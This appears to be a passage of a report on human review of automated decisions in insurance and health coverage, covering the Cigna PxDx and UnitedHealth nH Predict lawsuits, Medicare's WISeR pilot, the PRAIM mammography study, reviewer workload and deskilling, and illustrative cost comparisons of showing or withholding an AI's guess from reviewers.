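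Hiding the word "fraud" from her would not help, because the mistake is already in the file. She needs his wages week by week, or the time to phone his employer. The same could happen on the kitchen claim if software entered "duration of leak: several months" as a fact and the reviewer never saw the plumber's invoice.

Michigan's staff were also short of time. In a September 2014 report quoted by Government Technology, a contractor put older cases at 33% of the agency's workload and expected the backlog to continue. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) traces the system to the state's financial trouble after 2008, when the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion. The agency stopped the fully automatic findings in August 2015 and now has trained staff make them. The people it had accused waited nearly nine years for a settlement.

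### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, uses a process called PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) that compares the treatment on a claim with the diagnosis code the doctor submitted. If the codes match Cigna's policy, the claim can go through automatically. If they don't, the claim goes to one of Cigna's own doctors, called medical directors, to approve the refusal.

In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported from internal documents that doctors at Cigna refused more than 300,000 requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor refused roughly 60,000 in one month.

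At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours, about a third of one doctor's working time over two months. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, and Cigna would need about 74 doctors working on them full-time. The added cost gives an insurer a strong reason to keep legally required human review short.

In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side summarised its case, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says its doctors review the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". It told ProPublica that it created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings.

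Cigna has a reasonable point about claims that its policy plainly excludes, since a doctor may need only the two codes to recognize them. But the information Cigna lists does not include the patient's medical record. If a clinic typed the wrong code, or the record contains a good reason for an unusual test, a doctor who sees only the codes can't know. Cigna adds that its doctors can and would reverse a refusal on appeal if they received evidence of medical necessity, but that helps only the few patients who appeal.

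Patients sued Cigna in 2023. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) in their case is the most useful ruling yet on what counts as a human decision. The patients' plans promised that a medical director would decide medical necessity, and Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used the system. The judge rejected the idea that an algorithm may make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

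He also considered a California statute that lets only a competent licensed clinician refuse care as medically unnecessary. He reasoned that if doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each request, they could not even oversee the algorithm, so the patients had adequately alleged a violation. The patients sued before California's 2025 law on AI took effect, so an ordinary rule that a clinician must decide may already require more than a signature.

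The judge did not decide whether doctors spent 1.2 seconds on a claim, because a court at that stage assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true. He did find, from a Cigna medical officer's uncontradicted statement, that the insurance claims of three of the six plaintiffs had never gone through PxDx. He dismissed the patients' legal claim for unpaid benefits, but their legal claims over how Cigna made the decisions survived in part.

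By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that on October 30 the patients asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people. Under the schedule both sides proposed, Cigna would reply in January 2027. An earlier order set the trial for November 30, 2027, so a finding on how the doctors worked is probably more than a year away. A similar suit is under way in Connecticut.

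### UnitedHealth and the reviewer's authority

A reviewer with plenty of time can still lack the freedom to disagree with the AI's output. This is the main allegation about nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. It compares a patient with about six million others in a database and predicts how many days of care she will need after leaving hospital.

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man in Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to the lawsuit his family brought, UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, based on the tool's prediction. His family then paid for his care for nearly a year, until he died.

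According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the health news site STAT reported that internal documents set staff a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the days the tool predicted. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, it left staff almost no room for their own judgment. If it applied to an average, they could extend one patient's stay only by shortening another's. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, adds that staff who missed the target risked discipline.

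Withholding a model's guess from adjusters doesn't make their decisions independent if the insurer marks them down whenever they differ from the guess. Adjusters will soon learn to predict the guess and match it. The insurer could then show an examiner a file in which nobody saw the guess, although it had determined the outcome. An insurer that wants independent decisions has to judge its adjusters on whether they were right, which requires rechecking a sample of their cases.

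UnitedHealth gives a different account. A spokesperson for its Optum division told Becker's that staff do not use the tool to make coverage decisions (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). The spokesperson said the tool is a guide to the help a patient may need, and that decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the patient's plan. No court has yet decided which account is correct.

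The lawsuit is also the source of a widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate". The figure is the alleged share of appealed refusals that the company reversed, and only about 0.2% of patients appealed, according to the same complaint. Of 100,000 refusals, that would be 200 appeals and 180 reversals, with no information about the other 99,800. The newsletter cites firmer figures from federal investigators. Insurers reversed 97% of the appealed refusals that naviHealth had processed, but they also reversed about 95% of all appealed refusals of nursing-home care, so these figures show little about the tool in particular.

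The case has moved slowly. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) granted all or part of six of the plaintiffs' seven categories of requests for documents from UnitedHealth, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. In May the court reset the deadlines for expert evidence and for deciding whether the suit can cover a whole class of patients. The *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) shows that in August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth had raised a defence too late. That defence concerns whether patients can recover part of their premiums, not how staff used the tool.

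### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, the public insurance that mainly covers Americans over 65, rarely required approval before treatment until January 2026. That month, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs it, began a six-year pilot called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private companies use AI to help check requests for 13 kinds of service that the government considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain.

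WISeR has a version of the rule that only a person may refuse. CMS's *WISeR Payment Methodology* states that a licensed clinician must review every "non-affirmation", the programme's term for a refusal. Critics told TechTarget that this may not be enough because busy clinicians often defer to the AI (*CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*).

Early figures from Texas suggest that human review there changed many outcomes. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*, citing the Washington Post, reports that approvals rose from about 62% of requests at first to 84% after a physician's review. At those rates, physicians would have reviewed 380 of every 1,000 requests and approved 220 of them, or 58%. If they had simply signed what the software proposed, they would have approved almost none. But some of the 220 may have succeeded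 because the patient's doctor sent better records in the meantime, so the figures don't show how much of the increase came from the reviewer's own judgment.

In Washington State, the contractor Virtix Health refused more requests than it approved in the first three months, according to government records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026) obtained by suing CMS. Texas had the same rule on human review but ended up refusing about 16% of requests. Doctors in the two states may have sent different kinds of requests, and the figures may not count refusals in the same way. Still, a gap this large suggests that a clinician's signature alone does not make outcomes consistent.

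The contractors also have a financial reason to refuse. EFF reports that CMS pays them for requests they refuse, except when an appeal reverses the refusal, and that a poor quality score lowers the payment by only 5–10%. CMS says it designed the payment method to discourage wrong refusals, and it can also withhold payment or remove a contractor. The exception for appeals is a weak deterrent if Medicare patients appeal as rarely as privately insured patients do.

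Delay has been the clearest failure. The contractors are supposed to answer within 72 hours, but the records describe one request that was pending for 83 days. CMS ordered Virtix to submit a corrective action plan for missing the limit, according to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026). On a feedback form about Innovaccer, the contractor for Ohio, medical providers described patients crying in pain while waiting.

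About a month before the launch, Innovaccer had warned CMS that its software was not ready and that, until it was, the company would approve every request automatically. A company that is not allowed to refuse a request without a clinician can always protect patients from a backlog by approving everything, but Medicare then pays for any waste the reviews were meant to stop.

The only outcome study so far measured how much care patients received. In the first six months, steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other services by 19.5% in the six states compared with the rest of the country, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Hannah Neprash, one of the two researchers, cautioned that they could not tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Some of the drop could also have come from doctors who stopped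 requesting approval.

None of these figures shows how long WISeR clinicians spend on a request or how often they overrule the software. Healthcare Dive reports that members of Congress have asked CMS how many refusals contractors reverse after a discussion with the patient's doctor. That number would help, but it would be more useful to compare each software recommendation with the clinician's decision.

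### A screening programme that left doubtful scans unmarked

The largest deployment that resembles withholding is in medicine. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 463,094 women in Germany's breast-screening programme. The study, called PRAIM, covered 12 sites and 119 radiologists. Two radiologists read every set of X-rays, as the programme normally requires, and the AI made no decisions on its own.

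What a radiologist saw depended on the AI's score:

| The AI's assessment | What the radiologist saw |
|---|---|
| Very unlikely to show cancer | A "normal" tag in the list of scans |
| Unsure | No tag and no suggestion |
| Very likely to show cancer | Nothing at first, then an alert marking the suspicious area if she had judged the scan normal |

The system withheld its guess on doubtful scans, showed its confident "normal" guesses from the start, and held back its confident "suspicious" guesses until the radiologist had committed to an answer. When a scan had no tag, she knew the AI had not rated it clearly normal, but she could not tell whether the AI had rated it doubtful or highly suspicious.

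The researchers studied the AI software in routine use and counted a scan in the AI group if at least one of its two radiologists had used it. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 among the 260,739 women in that group and 5.7 per 1,000 in the other group, which is 17.6% more (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They called back slightly fewer women for more tests, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3, so they found more cancers without raising more false alarms.

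The study is weak evidence for withholding, though, because much of the gain may have come from AI guesses that radiologists did see. The late alert appeared on 3,959 scans and led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or about 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group. That is not far below the whole difference between the groups. The second radiologist might have caught some of those cancers anyway, so the alert's contribution may be smaller. No group of radiologists saw the AI's guess on doubtful scans, so the study cannot show whether hiding it helped.

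The alert is also better evidence for letting people decide first and then showing them a confident disagreement. An adjuster would first decide to refuse a claim, and then see that the model had 97% confidence that the policy covers the damage. This would catch some of her mistakes without affecting her first reading.

In the other direction, radiologists followed up on some of the scans the AI had tagged as normal and found 20 cancers. A system that cleared those scans without a person would have missed the cancers.

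Radiologists in PRAIM chose for each scan whether to use the AI software, so the study was not randomized, and they could see the "normal" tags when they chose. They might have used the software more on easy scans, or on days when they had more time. The researchers adjusted for who read the scan and for the AI's assessment of it, but not for differences they had not recorded. They also had no follow-up on cancers that appeared between screenings, so they could not count the cancers each group missed. Several of the researchers worked for Vara, the company that makes the system.

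In PRAIM, the radiologists had the same complete images as the AI, and screening programmes already pay for two readers. Both conditions are rare in claims work. Claimants would benefit less from the same software if it sent cases to a single adjuster who had only part of the file.

### How a queue uses up the reviewer's time

An insurer can start with a generous plan for human review and lose it through growth in the number of claims. Suppose a team can decide 100 claims a day. A simple queueing model gives the average time from a claim's arrival to its decision as

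1 ÷ (claims the team can decide per day − claims that arrive per day)

| Claims arriving per day | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|
| 80 | 0.05 working days (24 minutes) |
| 95 | 0.2 working days (about an hour and a half) |
| 99 | 1 working day |

When arrivals rise from 80 to 99, the work grows by about a quarter, but the average delay grows by a factor of 20. This happens because claims don't arrive evenly and some take longer than others. A team with spare time catches up after a busy morning, while a team that is 99% occupied is still working through that morning's claims days later. At 100 arrivals, the average delay has no limit, and the queue tends to grow until the insurer intervenes.

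The formula assumes that arrivals are random, that review times vary widely, and that the team works through claims in order like one very fast reviewer. Real teams differ, but delays rise steeply near full capacity in almost any queue. In this model, about one claim in 20 takes more than three times the average, which at 99 arrivals means more than three working days, so a team that averages one day could regularly miss a 72-hour limit.

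The team's capacity also falls when software handles the easy claims. Suppose an insurer receives 700 easy claims a day, which take ten minutes each, and 300 hard ones, which take 30. The average is 16 minutes, so the insurer needs about 33 reviewers working eight-hour days. It then automates the easy claims.

Automating 70% of the insurer's claims removed only 44% of the work, because the remaining 300 claims a day take 30 minutes each, compared with the old average of 16. Reviewing them takes 150 hours a day, or 19 reviewers. A manager who uses the old average will conclude that ten are enough. Ten can decide only 160 claims a day, so the queue will grow by 140 a day unless they cut each review to 16 minutes.

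PRAIM gives some support for this. Radiologists spent about 40% less time on scans with a "normal" tag than on those the AI was unsure about. Some of that difference may be because the tag itself made them faster, not because the scans were easier.

Withholding the AI's guess can further reduce the number of claims a team can decide. This report assumed earlier that hiding the guess adds $20 of a reviewer's time per case. If that raises the cost of a review from $60 to $80, a team that could decide 100 claims a day can now decide only 75. If 80 claims arrive each day, a team that used to keep up will fall behind by five claims a day. If the insurer doesn't hire more reviewers, the ones it has may read less of each file, and the homeowner may then lose more from their haste than she gains from their independent judgment.

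The insurer can protect the reviewer by deciding in advance what happens when the average wait passes a limit, say two days. It could bring in trained staff from other work, or pay small claims the model would probably have paid anyway. It should not lower the threshold for automatic refusals, because that would make a homeowner's chance of a human decision depend on how many other people filed claims that week.

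### Tired reviewers and lost skill

Even a reviewer with enough time for each claim may decide less well after a day of hard ones. Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues (2010), in *Long Radiology Workdays Reduce Detection and Accommodation Accuracy*, had 40 radiologists look for fractures in 60 sets of bone X-rays before and after a day's work. The chance that they rated a fractured bone as more suspicious than a healthy one fell from about 88.5% to 85.2%. This loss is modest, but it would matter to an insurer that pays for review to reduce an 8% error rate.

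A much larger study found no such effect from long batches of work. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings of Screening Mammograms on Rates of Breast Cancer Detection* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) compared two ways of ordering the scans of almost 1.2 million women in England. Two readers went through each batch, either in the same order, as usual, or with one of them going backwards. If readers tire as a batch goes on, the second method should find more cancers, because the two would be tired on different scans. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when one went backwards and in 0.87% when both used the same order.

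Neither study tested people who receive only hard cases. Easy claims might give an adjuster a rest, so removing them could make her day more tiring. But they might also bore her and make her miss occasional mistakes. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reported that people searching images for an object missed 7% of objects that appeared in half of the images and 30% of those that appeared in one image in 100. By that reasoning, a queue full of doubtful claims could keep her alert. Checking a sample of the model's confident decisions is more worrying, because nearly every claim is fine and the rare mistake is easy to miss.

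Loss of skill is a separate problem from tiredness, and the best evidence for it comes from doctors who had AI help. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied examinations done without AI at four centres in Poland, before and after the centres introduced AI to find growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the introduction, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

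A fall of six points within months is large for experienced doctors. The study compared two periods without a control group, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. It also measured skill at spotting things on a screen, which may fade faster than skill at weighing an invoice against a policy clause.

Adjusters who see a guess on every claim get little practice at deciding alone. If they lose skill in the same way, they would be poorly prepared when the model fails or an unfamiliar storm makes its guesses worthless. Withholding gives them that practice on hard claims. But they no longer see the ordinary burst-pipe claims that taught them to recognise an odd one, and new adjusters would start with the hardest claims. No study has followed claims reviewers long enough to measure either effect.

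The blind sample described earlier would help here too. To catch the model's confident mistakes, an insurer would send reviewers 5% of its automated claims without showing them the model's guess. For every 1,000 claims that arrive, this would add 37 mostly ordinary claims to the 300 referred ones in the queue. About one file in nine would then be routine, and trainees could take those first.

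## Comparing the arrangements on one batch of claims

Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims. The model scores 7,000 of them at 0.90 or higher and the other 3,000 below that. Every figure in this calculation is illustrative, because nobody has measured most of the inputs needed to compare the arrangements.

A fair comparison has to count people's mistakes as well as the model's. In *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, Konuk, Welch and colleagues point out that if researchers count only the model's mistakes, a system that never answers looks best. They therefore add the mistakes that doctors make on the cases the model refers. They used ultrasound images of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients, with about 14 doctors assessing each examination. The doctors also made more mistakes on cases where the model was unsure, and past a certain point,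 referring more cases to them made the combined results worse.

Lonkar proposes a similar objective that includes the cost of review:

total cost = mistakes on automated claims + mistakes left after review + λ × reviewers' time

The weight λ sets how much an hour of review matters compared with a mistake. It is 1 here because everything is in dollars.

### The four arrangements

Most of the assumptions come from earlier examples:

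| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Claims scored 0.90 or higher | 6,000 "pay" and 1,000 "refuse", with 3% of each wrong |
| Doubtful claims | 1,500 "pay" and 1,500 "refuse", with 36% of each wrong |
| Cost of a mistake | $5,000 for a wrong refusal, $1,000 for a wrong payment |
| Time per review, at $120 an hour | 30 minutes with the guess shown, 40 with it hidden |
| Reviewers' error rate on doubtful claims | 12% with the guess shown, 8% with it hidden |

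Across all the doubtful claims, half of the reviewers' mistakes are wrong refusals and half are wrong payments. Under the earlier rule for disagreements, their error rate rises from 8% to 12% if they accept the AI's guess in one of every seven cases where they disagree with it.

Under both the warned-output and withholding arrangements, software handles the 7,000 claims with high-confidence guesses and people decide the rest. Under human review of every refusal, software pays every claim with a "pay" guess, whatever its confidence score, and reviewers decide the other 2,500 claims and can see the software's guess.

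Of the 1,500 doubtful refusals, 540 are wrong. A reviewer working alone would wrongly refuse 43 of these 540 claims. In the last arrangement, she sees the guess and also defers to it on a seventh of the other 497, so she wrongly refuses 114 in total. She makes 66 wrong payments, compared with 77 if she worked alone. Suppose reviewers of the 1,000 confident refusals overturn 20 of the 30 wrong ones and 20 of the right ones.

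| Arrangement | Wrong refusals | Wrong payments | Review hours | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on everything | 570 | 720 | 0 | $3.57 million |
| Warned output | 210 | 360 | 1,500 | $1.59 million |
| Withholding | 150 | 300 | 2,000 | $1.29 million |
| Human review of every refusal | 124 | 806 | 1,250 | $1.58 million |

Having people decide the doubtful claims saves far more than changing what they are shown. Still, withholding the AI's output costs $300,000 less than showing it with a warning. It takes an extra $60,000 of people's time but prevents 60 wrong refusals and 60 wrong payments, which together would cost $360,000.

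Human review of every refusal costs almost the same as showing the output with a warning, but it shifts losses from claimants to the insurer. Under human review, the insurer wrongly refuses 86 fewer claimants and wrongly pays 446 more claims.

An insurer could also have reviewers check every proposed refusal without seeing the AI's guess, which is close to what Mello and colleagues propose for health insurance. Wrong refusals would fall to 53, and the total cost would be $1.28 million, about the same as for withholding. These figures are a best case, because reviewers who receive only proposed refusals can infer the guess.

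This combination does well because doubtful payments are hardly worth reviewing in this batch. If the software pays all 1,500 of these claims, the mistakes cost $540,000. Reviewers who couldn't see the software's guess would make only 43 wrong payments, but they would also refuse 77 valid claims and their time would cost $120,000, bringing the total to about $547,000.

### Where the ranking changes

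Withholding is the cheapest of the four arrangements in the table, but only within certain limits. Changing one input at a time gives these:

| Input | Value in the batch | Withholding is no longer cheapest if the value is |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' error rate with the guess shown | 12% | Below 8.7% |
| Reviewers' error rate with the guess hidden | 8% | Above 11.2% |
| Extra time per claim when the guess is hidden | 10 minutes | Above 58 minutes |

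The gap between the two error rates matters most. An average mistake in this batch costs $3,000, so by the earlier inequality the gap has to be at least about two-thirds of a percentage point.

The extra time people take without the AI's output is unlikely to change the ranking by itself. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, people took 8% longer per statement without the AI's estimate (about 48.3 seconds, compared with 44.6). In the knee-scan experiment, clinicians took 49% longer without the AI. The assumed increase for this batch is 33%, and withholding would still be cheapest if each review took twice as long.

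But this result can reverse if the insurer can't hire more reviewers. Suppose the team has 1,500 hours, just enough for the warned output. At 40 minutes a claim, it can review only 2,250 doubtful claims with the guess hidden. If software acts on its guesses for the other 750, half of them refusals, the total cost rises to $1.86 million, which is more than the warned output costs. If software instead pays 750 claims with a "pay" guess, the total stays at about $1.29 million. An insurer with too few reviewers should therefore cut some reviews of doubtful payments before it cuts any reviews of doubtful refusals.

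Which arrangement is cheapest also depends on the cost of a wrong refusal. Withholding is the cheapest of the four until that cost reaches about $16,000, above which human review of every refusal is cheapest. A cost that high is plausible when a refusal means a missed treatment. Withholding costs less than the warned output whenever a wrong refusal costs more than zero.

The ranking can also change as the model improves. If its error rate on the doubtful claims fell from 36% to below 10.7%, acting on everything would cost less than withholding. Amin and colleagues prove that such a threshold always exists in their theoretical model when people treat overlapping evidence as independent. An insurer should therefore repeat the calculation whenever it replaces the model.

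### Measuring the model's mistakes

The insurer can measure some of these inputs before the model affects any claim. In silent running, which Lonkar calls shadow mode, the model scores incoming claims while staff decide them as usual, without seeing its output. The insurer can then count how many claims would fall below the threshold. If it also has reliable answers for a random sample of the claims, it can estimate how often the model is wrong above and below the threshold.

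The Nordic insurer If P&C came close to this when it ran a language model beside its claim handlers for five months. The handlers worked as before, but the model was not running silently, because its findings went to investigators. Khayatbashi and colleagues report that among 3,743 claims, the handlers identified 68 parts that needed special treatment and the model identified 1,034. Investigators opened cases on 26, which the company treated as confirmed. Both the model and the handlers had found 18 of these, the model alone five, and the handlers alone three.

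Those 26 cases are a poor guide to the model's accuracy, because the company's few investigators chose which cases to check by business criteria. The earlier test results may not apply either, because about half of the test claims contained such a part and most live claims probably do not, so false alarms could make up a larger share of the findings. If the model detected real parts and raised false alarms at the same rates as in the test, fewer than half of its 1,034 findings would be right. The company's experts still considered the total plausible. Checking 200 randomly chosen findings would have given a much better estimate of accuracy.

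Once the model is deciding claims, the insurer can audit its decisions with the blind sample described earlier. A plain 5% sample of this batch would contain only 50 refusals, one or two of them mistaken. Lonkar recommends sampling rare but serious cases more heavily, then adjusting the estimates for the uneven sampling. The insurer could check 300 of the 1,000 automated refusals and 300 of the 6,000 automated payments. If it found nine mistakes in each sample, it would estimate 30 wrong refusals (9 × 1,000 ÷ 300) and 180 wrong payments (9 × 6,000 ÷ 300).

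The reviewers who do this audit also make mistakes. If a reviewer is wrong on 3% of the 300 refusals, she will disagree with the model on about 17, and only half of those will be the model's mistakes. Counting every disagreement as a model error would therefore double the model's apparent error rate, so someone else has to check the disagreements first.

### Testing what reviewers do with the guess

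To learn how reviewers respond when the guess is visible and when it is hidden, the insurer needs the randomized test suggested earlier, in which reviewers see the guess on only half of the referred claims. Silent running and the audit can't show this. The insurer should also record how long each review takes.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses a similar experiment that a court in Dane County, Wisconsin, allowed on cash bail decisions. A judge saw a risk score's recommendation in 948 randomly chosen cases and decided another 943 without it. Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it from 69.9% to 75.5%, but did not significantly improve the accuracy of the decisions. An insurer that measured only how often its staff agreed with the model could therefore wrongly conclude that the model had improved their decisions.

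In the insurer's test, the number of claims needed in each group is roughly

7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

where p and q are the two error rates. The 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. To tell 8% from 10%, the formula gives about 3,200 claims in each group, or 3,300 with a common correction that makes the test slightly stricter. The batch supplies 1,500 per group, so the insurer would need more than two such batches. One batch is enough to tell 8% from 11%.

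At the break-even point, where the rates are 8% and 8.67%, the insurer would need to test about 27,000 claims in each group. A test that large is rarely worth running, because the two arrangements cost nearly the same at that point. If hiding the guess didn't affect errors, it would waste only $60,000 per batch.

Showing the same reviewer the guess on some claims but not others complicates the comparison, because the reviewer might learn from the visible guesses how the model treats stained floors, and then work out the hidden ones. Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that a recommendation in one case doesn't affect the judge's decisions in later ones. They used only first arrests to make this assumption more credible.

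*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) avoids mixing the arrangements in this way by giving each participant in its experiment, a hiring game, only one type of recommendation. Recommendations designed to complement what participants already knew led to better decisions than standard recommendations did, and better decisions than the person or the algorithm made alone. An insurer could add a third group that uses a similar screen.

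If each reviewer works under only one arrangement, a few unusually good adjusters could distort the result, so the insurer would need many reviewers as well as many claims. Agarwal and colleagues instead had each participant work under all five arrangements in random order. They also checked that their conclusions held using only the data from each participant's first arrangement. A claims department could do the same, with each adjuster spending a few weeks under each arrangement.

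An insurer that can't randomize can still estimate the effect of sending claims to a reviewer by comparing claims just below the threshold with claims just above it. A claim scored 0.899 is much like one scored 0.901, but only the lower-scoring one goes to a reviewer. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (2024) uses this method, known as regression discontinuity. The estimate applies only near the threshold, though, and cannot show whether reviewers would do better if they could see the AI's guess.

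### Why old records mislead

An insurer might try to avoid the experiment by combining records it already has. It could run the model on last year's claims, keep the model's guess where the score is high, and use the reviewer's old decision where the score is low. Konuk and colleagues did a similar calculation, using doctors' existing assessments in place of their decisions on referred cases. They note that evaluating many other ways of combining doctors and AI would need new data on human decisions or a reliable simulation.

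The fact-checking experiment shows how large this error can be. The decisions of people working without AI estimates would lead one to predict 61% accuracy on statements the AI rated as probably false and 74% on those it rated as probably true. People who saw a simple three-level signal were right on 73% and 78%, respectively.

In that case, old records would have made people with AI look worse than they were. In the hospital experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, old records would have made withholding look better than it was, because clinicians missed more treatments when the system deferred than when they had no AI. Since the error can go either way, the insurer can't just add a safety margin. If its records showed an 8% error rate but reviewers got 11.5% wrong once they knew the model had withheld a guess, withholding would cost $1.61 million, more than showing the output with a warning.

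The test should also use the real claims screen, because Jabbour and colleagues caution that hiding one output among several may not have the same effect as hiding the only one.

### Finding the right answer on a disputed claim

All of these tests need a reliable answer for each claim. In Konuk and colleagues' study, laboratory examination of the tumour tissue provided the answer, but a claim file rarely contains such decisive evidence.

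Lonkar recommends that two people label each critical item independently and that a third resolve their disagreements. For claims, none of the three should know the model's guess, the original decision, or whether the original reviewer saw the guess. The third person needs more time and the authority to gather evidence. On the kitchen claim, she could ask a plumber to examine the split pipe for corrosion.

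She should also record why the first two disagreed, and the insurer should keep their original answers. Lonkar distinguishes a labeller's mistake, ambiguous evidence, ambiguous rules and documents that contradict each other. All four could occur on the kitchen claim. One adjuster may have overlooked the invoice, or the stain may fit both causes. The policy might not say how to treat a pipe that leaked slowly before it burst, or the invoice and the homeowner's email might give different dates. If the evidence cannot settle the claim, the insurer should label it ambiguous and report such claims separately, because forcing an answer would count some reviewers' reasonable decisions as errors.

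Even one extra review of each of the 6,600 claims in the larger test would cost $528,000, at $80 per review. If hiding the guess lowers the error rate by two points, it saves $120,000 per batch, so recovering the cost of the test would take more than four batches.

Ben-Michael and colleagues offer a way to compare the arrangements without knowing which refused claims were valid. An insurer seldom learns this, just as a judge who requires cash bail never learns what the person would have done if released without it. Suppose claims are randomly assigned so that reviewers decide 1,500 with the AI's guess shown and 1,500 with it hidden, and the insurer audits only the claims they pay. It finds 660 valid payments in the first group and 690 in the second. Because the assignment was random, both groups should contain about the same number of valid claims, so reviewers made about 30 fewer wrong refusals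 when the guess was hidden, though the insurer doesn't know the total number of wrong refusals in either group.

The audit of payments also gives the difference in wrong payments, so the insurer can compare the two arrangements whatever price it puts on a wrong refusal. But chance differences in the number of valid claims now add noise. The insurer would need about 9,700 claims in each group to detect a difference of this size reliably, compared with about 1,900 if it knew the right answer for every refusal.
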